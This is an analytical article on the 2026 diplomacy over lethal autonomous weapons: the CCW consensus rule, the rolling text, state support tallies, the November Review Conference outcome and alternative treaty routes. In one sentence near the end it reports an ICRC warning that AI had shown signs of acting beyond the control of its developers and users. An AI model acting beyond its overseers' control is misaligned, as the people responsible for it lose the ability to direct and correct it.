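UNIDIR has worked on autonomous weapons more directly than its director's speeches suggest. On 3 July 2026, the last day of Geiß's trip to Beijing, it launched a compendium of scenarios. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (Lopez Conte, 2026) presents these scenarios, which explore possible uses of lethal autonomous weapons and the difficulties of complying with humanitarian law. They could help negotiators, because Guterres's ban depends partly on whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and that is easier to judge for a particular weapon in a particular place. However, the compendium is the institute's research, not evidence of Geiß's own opinion.

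In 2026, UNIDIR gave more prominence to another project, its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a voluntary guideline for companies. It launched the framework in A Coruña with the UN human rights office, after a meeting that included collaborators from Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. In its outlook for 2026, UNIDIR singled out the framework as a way to put itself at the forefront of AI governance. The outlook does not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons, although Guterres's deadline fell that year.

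The ICRC argues that binding rules would help industry by giving developers clarity and sparing them costly redesigns. A voluntary framework can provide some of that clarity sooner, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. This does not mean Geiß prefers guidelines to a treaty. UNIDIR can draft guidelines with willing companies, but only governments can conclude a treaty.

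## What the negotiations show about the deadline

A treaty by the end of 2026 was never realistic in Geneva, the forum that governments had chosen. The experts drafting rules there had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the conference that could have given them that mandate opened on 16 November 2026, six weeks before the deadline. States could have finished on time only by negotiating elsewhere, but many of those that wanted a treaty preferred to keep trying in Geneva.

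### How one state can stop a negotiation

The CCW is a framework treaty, and states add rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. There are now five, and each binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, often cited as a ban adopted before anyone had used the weapon, had 111 parties in May 2026, compared with 128 for the convention. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly wanted a sixth protocol.

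Because the parties decide by consensus, a single objection can block procedural decisions as well as substantive ones. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day of the November conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference's final document.

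Consensus had also shaped the timetable. In November 2023, four months after the New Agenda for Peace came out, the parties told their Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). The instrument might be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines. The group's report was due at the end of 2026, the year by which Guterres had asked for a finished treaty.

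### What the rolling text would have banned

Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, which is why diplomats call it the rolling text. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), follows the two-tier approach fairly closely. It first prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with humanitarian law for some other reason. It also prohibits using any lethal autonomous weapon against civilians, or when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

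The regulations require human judgement and control and list ways to achieve them, such as limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. Operators should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and its software should not be able to change the mission significantly without a human.

The draft's prohibitions would have changed little, because the law already forbids armies to attack civilians or use indiscriminate weapons. Most of the new material was in the regulations, which mostly used the verb "should". The draft dealt with human control only in the regulations, whereas Guterres had made the lack of it part of his test for a ban. The draft would not have banned outright the tank hunter that nobody supervises, though its owner would have had to explain how humans controlled it.

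The draft also did not prohibit weapons that target people, so it did not clearly ban a drone that hunts riflemen. One of its recommended measures was to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which, taken literally, excludes people, but a government could have treated this as advice.

The group adopted a shorter version by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France regretted the loss of limits on software that alters its own mission. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC pointed out that a ban on unpredictable weapons was left out of the final text despite broad support.

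In den Bosch nevertheless called the outcome "a monumental result". The governments had agreed for the first time on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which even the United States praised. The governments also kept the limits on targets, area and duration. France thought the report confirmed the division between prohibitions and regulations. The report's structure may reflect that division, but the two prohibitions that the ICRC cares about most were missing.

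### How many states wanted a treaty

Supporters of a treaty cite several large numbers, which measure support for different things. In 2025, 156 states voted for the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which Austria, Brazil and 19 other states had put forward. Such resolutions do not oblige anyone to join a treaty. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee went further and called on the CCW parties to move to negotiate an instrument, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. An instrument need not be binding, so some of the 163 may have wanted only guidelines.

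The usual figure of 130 states supporting a binding instrument comes from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by the research arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The 130 include every state that has expressed general support since the monitoring began. The same tally found 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority. However, the 76 had endorsed versions of the text that predated the September cuts, and some had not yet said they wanted the result to be binding.

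Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots published another count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The count is lower than 130, probably because it reflects positions that governments took at the conference rather than everything they had said over the years.

Support was lower among the 26 most active countries at the March 2026 session. Of these, 13 favoured a legally binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Under the consensus rule, any party could block the treaty by objecting, and at least two were firmly opposed.

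### What forecasters expected

In October 2025, Mei Ching Liu of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore wrote in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a treaty was unlikely to be ready in 2026. One reason was that the review conference would come at the end of the year, so even if every state agreed to negotiate, talks could realistically begin only after 2026. She was right about the timing. She also thought the experts would probably not reach consensus on the elements, but they did, partly by deleting what they disagreed about.

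In den Bosch's remark in March 2026 that the deadline would realistically be missed came later and needed less foresight. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that he thought the difficulty of agreeing even on non-binding elements showed how hard progress would be. He did not oppose new rules, though, and wanted states to hurry, since otherwise "we will be overtaken by technological developments". By that June, when Geiß voiced his doubts in Beijing about a military AI convention, pessimism about the treaty was the usual view in Geneva.

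These forecasts assumed that states would stay in the CCW. A process outside it could have been much faster. In December 2016, the General Assembly authorised talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and participating states adopted the text in July 2017. If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had secured a similar mandate in 2024 or 2025, they might have met the deadline. Instead, according to Liu, the Assembly's resolutions of 2023 and 2024 led to a conference in Vienna and two days of informal consultations in New York.

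### What the Review Conference decided

The November conference had several proposals for what the experts should do next. 日本時事新聞 compared the main ones with the final decision:

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Timetable | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
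| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Early in the week, a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan was weakened during the final night. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold clearly wants a treaty and relied partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings, but his account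 fits the final wording.

Under the decision, the group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts must examine how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states comply with it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. They are also supposed to recommend in their 2028 report whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The report also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States could block the recommendation.

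The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward", while swissinfo described it as a "minimal consensus" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The group must now write an instrument and not only a list of its elements, which is some progress. But the parties had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, when they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and the five years since then produced no binding rule. Even if everything goes well, the parties will not decide whether to adopt a protocol until two years after Guterres's deadline.

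### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Russia oppose a treaty because they think humanitarian law, which already forbids all indiscriminate weapons, is enough. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia added that it saw no convincing case for further prohibitions, that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

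In a working paper on 4 November, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document because governments could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as the technology changed.

The ICRC agrees that existing law applies but objects that the experts mostly restated general principles, which leave hard cases, such as the drone that hunts riflemen, open to argument. The bans the ICRC wants would settle those cases. After the conference, the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and warned that AI had shown signs of acting beyond the control of its developers and users.

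Russia's position on human control makes the ICRC's case stronger. If every state may define control for itself, the same drone could be lawful for one army and unlawful for another, which is what Austria meant when it warned of "a myriad of national approaches". The American point about flexibility is harder to answer, since software changes faster than treaties do. But the United States wanted until the end of 2029 to produce the first version of its non-binding document, while the seven states thought they could draft a protocol in a year. Ratification would have taken more time, but the American route was still not obviously faster.

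### Ways around the veto

One alternative is to use Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. He then asks the other parties for their views, and if a majority agree, he convenes a negotiating conference that all states may attend. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the majority at 65 parties, five fewer than had endorsed negotiations by September.

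That majority may not hold, because many of the 70 had asked for negotiations "within the CCW" by its normal methods, not for a conference forced on Russia and the United States. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 at the September meeting, but South Africa, which also wanted a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks outside the convention's framework. Article 8 also requires new protocols to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", which states agreed by consensus in 1980, so a government that opposed the protocol could attend the conference and claim a veto.

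The General Assembly offers a simpler route to a treaty, because it decides by vote. Since 163 states backed October's resolution, supporters could probably win a vote to open treaty talks, although some of those states would hesitate to back a treaty negotiated outside Geneva. Willing states could also negotiate a treaty without the UN. In den Bosch had warned in March that some might do this if the CCW failed to agree.

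The main objection is that the states with the most advanced weapons would not join a treaty. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without the United States, Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unrestricted. South Korea and India also warned in September against splitting the work between forums. States that join a treaty may also leave it when they feel threatened, as several European countries recently did with the landmine ban because of Russia.

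Staying in the CCW would not guarantee that Russia and the United States join either, because they could let a protocol through by consensus and then decline to join it. Consensus would produce a text that they had at least accepted, but so far seeking it has meant removing nearly everything they disliked. A treaty among willing states could include the ban on targeting people. It would bind only its members, but it would also put pressure on companies and allies outside it, and it could set a standard by which others judged a drone that hunts riflemen.
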